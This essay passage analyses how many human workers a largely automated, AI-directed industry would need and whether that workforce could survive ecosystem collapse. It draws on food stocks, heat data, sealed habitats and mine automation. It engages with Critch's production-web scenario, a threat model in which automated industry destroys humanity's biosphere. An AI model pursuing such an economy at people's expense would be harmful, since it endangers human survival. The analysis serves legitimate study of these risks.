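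In the rough count, limiting households to necessities might reduce the labor needed to support each worker from 0.6 workers to 0.3. The total would then fall from 6–41 million workers to 4–24 million. The saving is modest because the count already excludes most luxury production, except what these workers consume.

AI could reduce the number further by directing people's work. Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, following instructions from an AI that supplies the expertise. Lee thinks a whole society could in theory run this way at least a decade before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

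Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The figure combines three gains. The best workers at a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and AI coaching might bring everyone up to their level or beyond. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers displaced by AI could also move into manual work, which might double output again.

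That last gain doesn't help here, because it comes from adding manual workers rather than needing fewer. Without it, the tenfold gain becomes fivefold. Even that may be optimistic, since some of the best firms' advantage presumably comes from better equipment, which an earpiece can't provide. In energy, the IEA's report on 2024 found that current uses of AI did little to reduce demand for workers in construction, operations and maintenance. More than half of energy workers do applied technical jobs such as wiring and pipefitting, compared with a quarter of workers across the economy.

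Lee rejects Cotra's suggestion that an AI civilization might get by with only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. His main objection is that the tasks robots leave to people are geographically scattered. If the supply chain needs a material from a mine in Chile, it needs a person at that mine. He thinks a society of AI-directed workers would take tens of millions of people.

Arithmetic supports his case against the lowest estimates. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about four people working 40-hour weeks, so one such post at each of Globaia's 394 sites would need more than 1,600 workers. Some of those sites are offices that could close, but the atlas also leaves out most of the world's substations, warehouses and repair depots. Ten posts at each of 10,000 sites would need about 420,000 workers, not counting the people who grow food. A total of a few thousand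 would require most sites to run unstaffed.

If AI direction made every worker five times as productive, including those who grow the food and build the houses, the estimates would look like this:

| Workers needed | If industries shrink to computing's share | If industries must run at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Households consume as they do today | 6–41 million | 220–450 million |
| Necessities only | 4–24 million | 130–250 million |
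| Necessities only, with AI directing the work | 0.5–4 million | 19–38 million |

The estimate depends most on whether industries can shrink. Moving from the left column to the right multiplies it by 11 to 36, while AI direction divides it by about 7 and giving up luxuries by less than 2. Lee's tens of millions for an AI-directed society fits the right-hand column, and the commenter's 500,000 to a million is at the bottom of the left-hand column. Much of their disagreement could therefore be about how far a mine, a port or a toolmaker can shrink and still work. Engineers could study this question industry by industry.

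## How damage to ecosystems reaches industrial workers, and whether they could be sheltered

Machine industry's dependence on the biosphere matters only if environmental damage reaches its workers, whether it needs half a million of them or 450 million. Damage doesn't always reach them. For example, a drought in Kansas does not close a chip plant in Taiwan, and the technicians in that plant already breathe filtered air during their shifts.

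Damage can reach them through food, water, heat and air, at very different speeds.

### Food, water, heat and smoke

Food is probably the most important route, because most crops are harvested once or twice a year and the world keeps only a modest reserve between harvests. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization forecasts that cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season will equal 32.4% of a year's use, or just under four months' supply (FAO, 2026). If crops failed everywhere in one year, prices would rise as soon as traders saw the crops failing, and shortages would follow within months.

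Scarce food goes to whoever can pay, so industrial workers would not be the first to go hungry. A lithography engineer can outbid almost anyone for food, although a cobalt miner in the Democratic Republic of the Congo can't. Losing a tenth of the world's harvest might therefore kill a great many people and barely affect chip production, except through the mines. The argument from labor holds only if the loss is much larger or lasts.

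The location of grain stocks matters too. FAO attributes much of this season's rise in stocks to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where disruptions are holding back exports. While it is held there, that wheat does little for a miner on another continent. World cereal production for 2026 should still reach about 3 billion tonnes, the second-highest total on record, but in December FAO's chief economist, Maximo Torero Cullen, warned that cereal markets "remain highly vulnerable to further shocks".

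Contaminated water can harm workers sooner than a failed harvest does. In August 2014 a bloom of toxic algae in Lake Erie contaminated the water supply of Toledo, Ohio, and the city told nearly half a million people not to drink from the tap. Boiling the water would only have concentrated the toxin. The warning lasted less than three days, and bottled water arrived from outside. Over longer periods, water shortages affect workers mostly through food shortages, because farms take about 70% of the fresh water people withdraw from rivers and aquifers.

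Heat can kill within hours. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Scientists measure this combination of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Sherwood and Huber proposed in 2010 that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for more than about six hours, and later laboratory tests on young, healthy volunteers found that their bodies began to overheat at around 31°C. Damage to ecosystems adds to the danger by releasing carbon stored in forests and soils and by removing plants that cool the land by evaporating water.

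Damaged land pollutes the air mainly through smoke. Lancet Countdown's *2025 Report* (2025), an annual assessment of climate and health, estimates that fine particles from wildfire smoke killed a record 154,000 people in 2024. That is about one person in 50,000, far too few to stop an industry. But a fire can stop an industry by driving its workers away. In May 2016, a wildfire forced more than 80,000 people out of Fort McMurray, the Canadian town that serves Alberta's oil sands. Production fell by roughly a million barrels a day, although the fire left most of the plants undamaged.

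### Oxygen would last

Critch's production web destroys humanity partly by depleting the oxygen in the air. Oxygen depletion is the least plausible of his three examples, at least on any timescale that matters to a workforce.

Photosynthesis takes about 2,000 years to replace all the oxygen in the atmosphere, according to a plant physiology textbook that BioNumbers' *Time for O2 replenishment by photosynthesis* quotes. Other estimates run as high as 9,000 years. If photosynthesis stopped, the oxygen would last much longer than that. Animals and microbes use up oxygen by breaking down organic matter, and they would soon run out of organic matter to break down.

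The size of that stock limits how much oxygen the air could lose. Plants, animals and soils hold very roughly 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Turning all of it into carbon dioxide would take about 8,000 billion tonnes of oxygen, and the atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes. So if every plant died and rotted completely, the air would lose less than 1% of its oxygen. Burning the world's fossil fuels as well, which hold about 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon by the textbook's estimate, would take another 2 or 3%. By comparison, people in La Paz, high in the Andes, already get about a third less oxygen in each breath than people at sea level. Weathering rocks would absorb the rest of the oxygen over millions of years.

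The carbon dioxide would be a bigger problem. If all 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon ended up in the air, the concentration would rise from about 430 parts per million to about 1,800. This is an upper limit, because the oceans would absorb part of the carbon and the rotting would take decades or longer. People can breathe air with that much carbon dioxide, and many sit in stuffy classrooms with more, but it would heat the planet greatly. Even below that limit, if the forests died, heat would endanger workers long before lack of oxygen did, and hunger would endanger them well before either.

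### Hours lost to heat

Among the ways ecosystem damage reaches workers, heat has the most data. The Lancet Countdown estimates that the world lost a record 639 billion potential working hours to heat in 2024, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. With about 3.8 billion workers, that is an average of 168 hours each, or about four weeks of full-time work.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, projected that the world would lose 2.2% of its working hours to heat in 2030, equivalent to 80 million full-time jobs (UN News, 2019). At 2,400 hours a year per job, that is about 190 billion hours, less than a third of the Countdown's figure for 2024.

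Part of the gap may come from assumptions about shade. The ILO's main projection assumes that everyone works out of the sun. Perry World House's *Impact of Heat Stress on Labor Productivity and Decent Work* notes that the loss rises to 3.8% of hours, or 136 million jobs, if they work in the sun. Neither the ILO nor the Countdown counts hours from timesheets. Carbon Brief's *More than half a trillion hours of work lost in 2023* explains that the Countdown's researchers use temperature, humidity and the energy a job typically uses to calculate how much work the heat would have prevented. Their total therefore includes hours that laborers worked anyway because they needed the money.

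Heat affects machine industry mainly by slowing the people who grow its workers' food and put up its buildings. The ILO expects agriculture to account for 60% of the working hours lost to heat in 2030 and construction for 19%. All other work, including that in mines, factories, power stations and offices, accounts for the remaining 21%, which is less than half a percent of the world's working hours.

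Geography also protects the most specialized workers. The UK lost just over 5 million potential work hours in 2024, or about nine minutes per worker. The ILO expects the worst effects in West Africa and South-East Asia. Indonesia, in South-East Asia, mines more than half of the world's nickel, while the companies that make lithography machines are in the Netherlands and Japan.

Heat injures many workers but kills relatively few. The ILO estimates, as reported in Macao News, that over 2.4 billion workers are exposed to heat stress, with 22.85 million injuries and 18,970 deaths a year. That is about one injury a year for every 105 exposed workers and one death for every 127,000. These workers can rest, drink and come back the next day, so the figures are a poor guide to injuries and deaths in a climate where they could not.

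### What happened when workers stayed home

The COVID-19 closures of 2020 came closer to a sudden loss of labor. South Africa began a national lockdown in late March, and its statistics agency found that mining output in April was about 47% lower than a year earlier. The remaining output still depended on workers. Coal mines that supplied power stations had stayed open, and from mid-April the government let other mines return with up to half their staff.

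Peru also closed most of its mines for weeks, and its copper output for the year fell by about an eighth. Chile, the largest producer, lost only about 1%. Its mines kept running with smaller crews, partly by postponing construction and other less urgent work. This kept existing pits producing but delayed new ones, so it could not have gone on for many years. World copper production hardly changed, because other countries made up most of what Peru lost.

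These figures show that output falls within weeks when miners stay home, and that an industry of many similar sites can absorb the closure of some of them. But they are weak evidence about a lasting collapse, because the miners were alive and at home, eating food that farmers and truck drivers were still supplying, and they came back when governments let them.

Electricity companies had the opposite problem of keeping a few essential people working whatever happened outside. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid, moved 37 volunteers into trailers at its two control centers on 23 March 2020 and kept them there for eight weeks. NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020) called this "total sequestration from the outside world". NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) lists the volunteers as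 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers.

The company did this because its operators were hard to replace. They need months of training on software that shows tens of thousands of data points and updates them every six seconds, according to Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. Some had run reactors on nuclear submarines. Other grid companies made similar plans. California's operator isolated critical staff, and PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States, had food and shelter ready, as Power Magazine reported. National Grid had 200 control staff living at work for 30 days at a time, according to WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*.

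The arrangement isolated the operators from a virus but left them dependent on almost everything else in New York. The volunteers lived on frozen pot pies and macaroni cheese for the first few days, until the supply problems eased, and the facilities team restocked whatever ran out. One operator's wife brought propane heaters. Outside the fence, line crews still repaired cables and power stations still ran. E&E News headed part of its report with the quotation "We could do it forever", and perhaps they could have, as long as trucks kept coming to the gate.

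It also relied on the safety of the volunteers' families, who visited on Thursdays and stood on the far side of the gate. The volunteers might have behaved very differently if their families had been starving.

### Rations for ten million

Still, New York's trailers suggest a serious objection to the whole argument. If machine industry needs only a small share of humanity, somebody could feed and shelter those people while the biosphere failed.

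Grain stocks seem to support the objection. Aid agencies plan emergency rations at about 2,100 kilocalories per person a day, and a kilogram of grain contains about 3,500. Ten million workers would therefore eat 6,000 tonnes a day, or 2.2 million tonnes a year. FAO expects cereal stocks to rise by 17.2 million tonnes this season, or 1.8%, which implies a total of around 970 million. UkrAgroConsult's *Global grain production to decline in 2026* reported FAO's June estimate of 952 million tonnes for the previous season. This season's increase alone could feed ten million people for almost eight years, and the whole stock could in principle feed them for about 440.

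No store of grain would last that long. Insects, mold and damp destroy some of it every year, and a large store loses the greatest share because most of it sits uneaten for decades. If each year a fraction *r* of the remaining grain spoils and people eat an amount *c*, a store of size *S* lasts (1/*r*) × ln(1 + *rS*/*c*) years. The table applies this formula to 970 million tonnes. The spoilage rates are assumptions, and the second and third rows use the largest populations, including families, implied by the earlier worker counts.

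| People fed | Grain eaten per year | No spoilage | 5% spoils each year | 10% spoils each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million workers alone | 2.2 million tonnes | 440 years | 63 years | 38 years |
| 90 million, if industries can shrink | 20 million tonnes | 49 years | 25 years | 18 years |
| 1 billion, if they must run at full size | 219 million tonnes | 4.4 years | 4.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Everyone, 8.2 billion | 1,800 million tonnes | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 6–7 months |

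At 10% spoilage, feeding nine times as many people only halves the time the grain lasts. Better storage would help more than a smaller crew, since dry wheat sealed without oxygen can stay edible for about 30 years. Miners and builders would need perhaps 3,000 kilocalories a day, which would shorten most of these times somewhat. Grain alone would not keep them healthy, so they would also need vitamins, fat and better protein.

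The first row is also unrealistic because it assumes ten million people would keep working while their children starved. The total should include families and the cooks, doctors and drivers who support the workers. The second row is therefore a better upper estimate, with enough food for about 20 years. By then many of the original workers would be retiring, and the survivors would need to have trained their children.

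The last row presents the main difficulty. If everyone shared the grain and nobody fed any to animals, it would last less than seven months. It would last for decades only if somebody kept nearly all of humanity away from it from the start. By most estimates about half of it is in China, much of it under state control, and few of the world's lithography engineers are there. The grain would have to reach mines, ports and toolmakers on several continents while billions of people along the way were going hungry.

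### Food without farms

Stored food eventually runs out, so a lasting shelter would also have to produce food. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group, studies how to do this if volcanic ash or smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years.

Sheltered workers could get protein from bacteria that live on hydrogen and grow in a tank. Electricity splits water to make the hydrogen, and the bacteria combine it with carbon dioxide, oxygen and ammonia to grow. Workers then harvest the bacteria and dry them into a powder that is mostly protein. In a 2021 study, García Martínez and colleagues estimated that emergency construction around the clock could meet 3 to 10% of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year. They thought this was slow compared with other emergency foods, but it would be ample for a sheltered workforce, because 3% of the world's needs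 is enough protein for about 240 million people.

The estimate assumes a world that can still build factories at full speed, and the existing industry is tiny. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, opened a plant in 2024 that can make 160 tonnes of this kind of powder a year. Ten million people eating 50 grams of protein a day would need about 1,750 plants of that size.

Other ALLFED studies examine making sugar from wood in converted paper mills and making fat from petroleum or coal. Germany made margarine from coal during the Second World War. Wood would run out if the forests died, but coal and oil would outlast any plausible sheltered population.

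Energy would not be the obstacle to feeding sheltered workers. A person's 2,100 kilocalories a day equal about 2.4 kilowatt-hours. If tanks turned a fifth of their electricity into food, which is optimistic for a whole diet, each person would need about 12 kilowatt-hours a day, or a continuous half kilowatt. Ten million people would need 5 gigawatts, a tenth of what CSIS projects that generative AI will need in the United States alone by 2030. Growing wheat under lamps would take perhaps ten to twenty times as much electricity, because plants waste most of the light. If the sun still shone, greenhouses with artificial nutrients would not need the lamps, even on bare rock.

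Drinking water would be even easier to supply. Desalinating a cubic meter of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, so providing 50 liters a day to each of ten million people would need only about 73 megawatts. Piping the water to a mine in the Andes would cost extra, though some Chilean copper mines already pump desalinated water up from the coast.

Workers fed on bacteria grown in steel tanks would still technically depend on the biosphere, since bacteria are alive, but they would depend on a few species instead of on soils, rivers and fisheries. A machine industry that destroyed farmland would not necessarily destroy the tanks.

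### How well sealed habitats have worked

Keeping people alive is much harder if they can't use the outside air. Engineers have tried keeping people alive without it mainly with space travel in mind. The recycling figures below are approximate, and teams measured them in different ways.

| Habitat | People at a time | Longest run | What it recycled | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
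| BIOS-3, Siberia | Up to 3 | 180 days, 1972–73 | Nearly all air, about 95% of water, about half of food | Electricity and the rest of the food |
| Biosphere 2, Arizona | 8 | 2 years, 1991–93 | Water and about four-fifths of food | Electricity, cooling and, eventually, oxygen |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing | 4 | 370 days, 2017–18, with two crews taking turns | About 98% of all materials by mass | Electricity and some food |
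| International Space Station | Usually 7 | Occupied since 2000, with changing crews | About 98% of water, about half the oxygen in exhaled carbon dioxide | Nearly all food, spare parts and new crews |

Biosphere 2 is the most instructive example because it tried to enclose whole ecosystems. Its builders put a small rainforest, a farm and an artificial ocean under 1.3 hectares of glass. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 21% to about 14%, and the crew became tired and short of breath until engineers pumped in more oxygen. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The plants might have restored the balance by absorbing the microbes' carbon dioxide, but much of it had reacted with the building's concrete.

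The Earth's oxygen is safe for millennia because there is so much air for each tonne of soil. The sealed glasshouse had very little air for its soil, so a small imbalance between oxygen production and use became dangerous within months. Any large sealed shelter would have to manage the same problem, probably with machines that make oxygen from water, as nuclear submarines do.

Size and cost are also obstacles to this approach. Biosphere 2 cost well over $100 million to build, or more than $12 million for each person inside. At that price, places for ten million people would cost over $125 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A standard design would surely cost less than a one-off experiment, but the cost per person would have to fall by a factor of hundreds to be affordable.

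Most environmental damage would not require a sealed habitat, because oxygen would still be plentiful and a shelter could filter outside air. A better comparison is the American station at the South Pole, where about 40 people spend the winter with no flights for some eight months. Nothing edible grows outside, and the cold would quickly kill an unprotected person. The crew lives on stored food and fuel and breathes the outside air. So people can work for a long time in a place with no useful ecosystem, provided that planes bring supplies every summer.

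### Which dangers a workforce could survive

Workers would be easiest to protect from contaminated water, smoke and heat at indoor workplaces. Equipment for all three is already on sale. Mponeng, a South African gold mine almost 4 kilometers deep, sends ice underground to cool tunnels where the rock exceeds 60°C, so that miners can survive working there.

A worldwide harvest failure would be much harder to survive, but a prepared workforce could probably manage it. Stored grain might feed the workers and their families for a decade or two, long enough to build tanks and greenhouses if industry kept running. Without preparation, they would have to secure the food within weeks or months, before everyone else ate it.

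Deadly heat or toxic air outdoors would be worse, because much of the work is outdoors and scattered. Lee's point about the mine in Chile applies to shelters too. A line crew can wear cooling vests and respirators for a few hours, but it has to get to the broken line, and the road, the depot and the fuel supply all need workers too. If the air became unbreathable everywhere, the precedents would be no help. The most people any habitat has kept alive for two years on recycled air is eight, and that habitat needed an emergency delivery of oxygen.

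The objection weakens the argument considerably. A small industrial workforce could outlast the farms, perhaps by decades, so the death of the biosphere would not stop machine industry as quickly or as surely as the five-step argument implies. It could still stop industry eventually, because the shelters would need workers to maintain them. Air filters clog, fermenters leak and cooling plants break down, and the people who fix them need shelter too.

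The earlier worker count assumed that supplying one worker's household takes 0.6 of another worker, whose household must also be supplied, and so on, which multiplies the total by 2.5. Sheltering workers could raise or lower this multiplier. Eating stored grain removes farm work while the grain lasts, and New York's trailers needed only six support staff for 31 operators, although most of the support came from outside. But the crew of Biosphere 2 spent much of their working time growing, processing and cooking food. If supporting each worker in a shelter took 0.9 of another worker, the multiplier would be 10, and the industry would need four times as many people. At 1.0 or above, supporting the people in the shelter would take all of their labor, leaving none for the mines and chip plants.

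## How far mining and refining run without people

In the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, driverless trucks carry iron ore to the crusher. Hauling is among the easiest mining jobs to automate. Evans explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled area, while drilling, blasting and repairs are less predictable.

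### From exploration to the crusher

A mine begins with exploration. Aerial surveys and software narrow the search, but crews still drill out long cylinders of rock for geologists to examine. Existing mines can run for a long time without more exploration. Gudai-Darri, an iron ore mine that Rio Tinto opened in the Pilbara in 2022, should last more than 40 years, according to International Mining's *Rio Tinto details technology leaps at Gudai-Darri upon official opening*. Machine industry could therefore reach adequacy, the point at which machines alone produce something, without exploring, but it could not become self-sufficient that way because deposits run out.

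Once a pit is open, rigs drill rows of holes for explosives, and this work is well automated. Pitts (2026) reports that one operator can supervise up to three surface rigs made by Sandvik, and that a Rio Tinto controller in Perth can plan work for up to eight. Other drills are tele-remote, meaning that a person operates them from a distance. This keeps the operator out of the dust, but the drill stops when the operator stops working.

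Blast holes are still filled mostly by hand. Workers walk along the rows, check each hole for depth and water, lower in a detonator, pump in explosive and seal the top with gravel. Smith (2026) reports in *Dyno Nobel prototypes new technology to remove humans from high-risk blast zones* that the explosives company showed investors a prototype in September 2026 that inspects and loads the holes autonomously, after five years of development. Underground, where large mines may blast up to 15 times a day, ABB has tested a robot with the mining companies Boliden and LKAB that finds the holes and fills them with nobody nearby. Both machines are promising, but they are still prototypes, and Cotra's test includes only robots that are already doing the work.

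The blast leaves a heap of broken rock, and at most surface mines a person in an excavator loads it into the trucks. Others drive bulldozers to clear spilled rock and shape the ground. Dozers run without an operator less often than trucks do (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, 2024). Underground loading is more often tele-remote. In one arrangement, a person fills the truck by remote control and the truck then drives itself to the stockpile (CORDIS, *Do we still need humans to work in mines?*).

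Driverless operation has gone furthest in hauling. More than 90% of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks drive themselves, Evans reports. At Roy Hill, another Pilbara mine, 78 converted trucks have moved over 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Rio Tinto's ore travels to port on a mostly driverless railway.

Mined iron ore first goes through a crusher, which workers operate remotely at some of Rio Tinto's mines. The company's *Gamers become miners* describes a plant operator who crushes rock from a desk 1,500 kilometers away. Iron ore of this quality needs little more than crushing and sorting by size. Copper ore needs much more processing because it is usually less than 1% metal. Mills grind it to powder, and tanks of bubbling water float the copper minerals to the surface. Software controls the flows and doses,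 while people clear blockages and replace the mills' worn steel linings. Some plants need very few workers. At Baorixile, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, central control lets coal washing, drainage, power supply and loading for transport run unattended, according to People's Daily (2026).

All of these machines break down. At Yimin, another Inner Mongolian coal mine, 100 driverless electric trucks visit stations that swap their batteries automatically in about five minutes. Mining Technology's *Yimin coal mine* gives the success rate as over 98%. If each truck needed three swaps a day, a 2% failure rate would mean six failures a day, and presumably somebody goes out to fix them.

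### Counting the driverless trucks

The usual measure of progress in mine automation is the number of autonomous haul trucks. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026. Mining Technology gives GlobalData's figures for the two previous years.

| Autonomous haul trucks | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
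| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The world total rose by 48% in the last year, and China accounted for about 95% of the increase. In 2025 the forecast was for close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, but the industry passed that number more than four years early. Cautious forecasts about automation in the rest of the mine may also be too low.

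These counts include autonomous-ready trucks, which are fitted for driverless operation but may still have drivers, so the figures should be too high. Yet People's Daily reports that over 4,000 driverless trucks were running in China by the end of 2025, more than GlobalData counted there seven months later. GlobalData therefore seems to miss some driverless trucks as well as include some trucks with drivers. Manufacturers' totals don't resolve the discrepancy because they measure different things. Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000 trucks, EACON has delivered its 3,000, and Tonly's 800 are on order (Skillings, 2026).

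An estimated 4.2% of key mobile equipment was autonomous, autonomous-ready or tele-remote in November 2025, up from less than 1% in 2020 (Robarts, 2025, *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*). This category includes haul trucks, surface drills, underground trucks and the low loaders that work in tunnels, but not excavators and dozers, which are harder to automate. Ten mines had 30% of the automated machines.

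Neither figure measures how far a mine can run without people. The 4.2% includes tele-remote machines, which by definition need a human operator, and even a driverless truck needs people to load it, repair it and pull it out of the mud. The share could reach 100% with all those people still at work. A mine's jobs depend on each other in sequence, like the 100 steps in making a chip, so the mine can run without people only when its least automated job can be done without them.

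Nearly 88% of China's driverless mining trucks work at open-pit coal mines. Coal matters to the power supply, and silicon smelters use some of it, but the truck figures are weak evidence of how much of the mining for a computer's copper, quartz and tin is automated.

### Who works at Gudai-Darri

Gudai-Darri is one of the most automated iron ore mines. It has 26 driverless haul trucks, five autonomous drills, and water carts that detect and spray dust on their own, according to Rio Tinto's *Gudai-Darri*. A robotic laboratory tests the ore, and driverless trains take it to the coast. Within a year of opening, the mine was producing at a rate of 43 million tonnes a year.

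Gudai-Darri has around 600 permanent jobs, International Mining reports. The Yimin mine used to need 1,200 drivers for about 300 ordinary trucks running day and night, or four drivers per truck. At the same ratio, Gudai-Darri's 26 trucks would need 104 drivers. By this rough comparison, driverless haulage removed about 100 jobs out of 700, or one in seven. Even counting the drills and water carts, the reduction would be less than a fifth.

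Even the 100 is probably too high, because driverless trucks also create jobs. Rio Tinto has about one controller in Perth for every 25 trucks, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, so Gudai-Darri's fleet might need only four or five people to keep a desk staffed around the clock. But controllers are only part of the new workforce. When the mining company BHP automated the trucks at South Flank, another Pilbara mine, it expected to create up to 60 specialist jobs, including controllers, field officers and service technicians (BHP, 2022). South Flank's 41 trucks would have needed about 164 drivers, so the net saving was about 100 jobs, at a mine that the state government expected to support more than 600, according to the Government of Western Australia's *BHP opens iron ore mine of the future*.

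BHP's job advertisement *Field Officer* (2025) describes what some of the new staff do. A field officer at South Flank checks that the map the trucks follow matches the ground, marks hazards for them to avoid and lowers speed limits where the road is poor. When a truck stops unexpectedly, the field officer recovers it. Such stops are part of ordinary operation. The BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks that could not handle rough roads at Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto mine, and driverless trucks have lost their grip on wet roads. BHP was also advertising that year for people to operate excavators, dozers and loaders at South Flank, about two years after the last truck driver had left the cab.

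Maintenance is the other large group of jobs. Rio Tinto acknowledges that it needs people on site at its Gudai-Darri mine for many jobs, including maintenance. At other mines, workers stop the reclaimer, a machine that scoops ore from a stockpile with a wheel of buckets, and remove parts one at a time. At Gudai-Darri they can change the whole wheel at once, which is quicker and safer but still takes people. The railway needs its own mechanics, with or without train drivers. Rio Tinto's *Rolling improvements reduce risk* describes a railyard that maintains more than 13,000 ore cars.

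All these people have to eat and sleep in a desert. Gudai-Darri's camp has 1,500 rooms for miners and the staff who look after them, according to Stantec's *Gudai-Darri Mining Camp Expansion Stages 1-4*. At Greater Nammuldi, about 400 people are on site at any time, alongside just over 50 driverless trucks. When the airline cancelled the evening flight to Perth during the BBC's visit, the camp had to find dinner and beds for another 150 people.

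### Spruce Pine after the flood

Iron ore is mined in many places, but the highest grades of natural quartz come mostly from the hills around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where Sibelco and The Quartz Corp mine them. Estimates of the town's share of world supply range from 70 to 90%.

High-purity quartz from Spruce Pine goes into the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon at over 1,400°C. The silicon itself usually comes from more ordinary quartz, although Cotra's sketch of the supply chain has high-purity quartz becoming the wafers. Manufacturers dip a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull out a single large crystal, which they slice into wafers. The crucible dissolves a little into the silicon, so any impurities in it end up in the crystal. It also softens in the heat, and manufacturers have to replace it after one crystal or a few. Wafer plants therefore continually use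 up Spruce Pine quartz.

Hurricane Helene reached the area in late September 2024, and around two feet of rain fell on the town in a few days. Both companies stopped work on 26 September. Floods cut the power, washed out roads and wrecked the railway. Sibelco could not reach some of its employees at first because the phones were down.

The quartz plants themselves had come through well. Sibelco found only minor damage and restarted production on 10 October, two weeks after stopping, and The Quartz Corp took some weeks longer. In the meantime, line crews restored the electricity, contractors reopened the roads, and employees returned to work while their town was still recovering. The railway company CSX needed about a year to rebuild its line, so trucks replaced the trains. Chip production continued throughout because the quartz companies and their customers had enough stock to last until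 supplies resumed.

Most of what needed repair after Hurricane Helene was outside the quartz companies' property. Robots that could run the mine and the plant perfectly would still have been without electricity. The recovery was also quick because only one region had flooded, so crews, fuel and machinery could come in from elsewhere.

Losing Spruce Pine for good would be a serious problem for wafer makers, but perhaps not a fatal one. Manufacturers can make very pure silica synthetically, and other countries have usable quartz, though these substitutes cost more or are less pure. People would have to build the plants to produce them while the old crucibles wore out.

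### Smelters and chemical plants

Spruce Pine's rock contains feldspar and mica as well as quartz, and the companies separate them by crushing, flotation and washing in strong acid. Nearly every material in a computer goes through similar processing. On an ordinary day, a refinery or chemical plant needs few people for its size because the material moves through pipes and software adjusts the valves. In 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that its AI had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days straight, a job that had needed an experienced operator's judgment.

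A headcount on an ordinary day misses most of the labor in a smelter. Molten metal wears away the brick that lines a furnace, and every few years a large crew has to shut the smelter down and rebuild the worn parts. BHP expects to need 1,600 workers for major maintenance at its Olympic Dam copper smelter in South Australia, due to start in mid-2027. The Premier of South Australia's *Major investment in copper vision* describes preparations that include up to 1,080 new bedrooms, plus kitchens and laundries. Even if the smelter ran without operators, it would still need those 1,600 people for the maintenance, or machines that can do masonry, pipefitting and welding in cramped spaces.

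Interruptions can also damage smelters. In December 2016 the aluminium smelter in Portland, Victoria, lost power for a few hours, and metal began to solidify in the pots where it is made. Workers spent months bringing the damaged pots back into use.

For specialty chemicals, the difficulty is purity. Chip plants coat wafers with photoresist, a liquid that hardens or dissolves where light strikes it, and a trace of the wrong substance can ruin it. In early 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist spoiled tens of thousands of wafers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and cost it about $550 million in revenue that quarter. TSMC noticed the problem only when the wafers had too many defects. Its engineers then had to trace the cause back through the process and agree on new tests with the supplier. A plant can run on automatic controls for years and still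 need people to deal with the rare fault that the controls don't detect.

Some of these materials are produced only as by-products. Nearly all gallium, which goes into power electronics and radio chips, comes from plants that refine bauxite to make aluminium. A machine industry that needed a few hundred tonnes of gallium a year would have to keep part of the aluminium industry running, and would depend on any people still employed there.

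### Picks and shovels

Other mining is barely mechanized. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produces around three-quarters of the world's cobalt. Large companies dig most of it with heavy machinery, but 100,000 or more people also dig it by hand, often in narrow tunnels they dug themselves. Their share of the country's output has ranged from a few percent when the price is low to perhaps 30% when it is high. Hand miners also supply much of the world's tantalum, used in the small components that steady a circuit's voltage, and some of the tin used in solder. The World Bank estimates that small-scale mining employs about 45 million people worldwide, more than twice the mining workforce assumed in the earlier headcount, although most of what they dig is not used in computers.

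Machines probably depend less on these hand miners than on the mechanics at Gudai-Darri. People dig cobalt by hand mainly because they are poor and the ore lies close to the surface. Industrial mines in Congo produce the same metal, and others in Australia and Brazil produce tantalum. If the hand miners stopped, prices would jump and some factories would run short for a year or two, but mechanized mines could expand. Buyers can sometimes do without cobalt as well. The driverless trucks at Yimin run on lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain none.

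### What would stop first

Gudai-Darri is one of the world's most automated mines, but it still can't sustain production without people. If everyone connected with it vanished, the trucks that were already full would drive to the crusher, dump their ore, return to the pit and wait beside an excavator with no operator. Output would fall to zero within hours.

Loading explosives, digging and dozing are the tasks that would first stop a mine running without people. They will probably be automated soon, since each is repetitive and suits a purpose-built machine. Dyno Nobel has a prototype for loading explosives, and Komatsu and Caterpillar are developing excavators, loaders and dozers that need no crew. Wang Danshi of the China National Coal Association, quoted in People's Daily, expects a few leading mines to extend driverless operation to drills, shovels and dozers within several years. Gernot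 Loidl, a mining researcher at the University of Leoben in Austria, told CORDIS that a fully autonomous underground mine was "still a few decades away", but added that AI could speed this up a great deal. The truck forecasts suggest that this caveat was justified.

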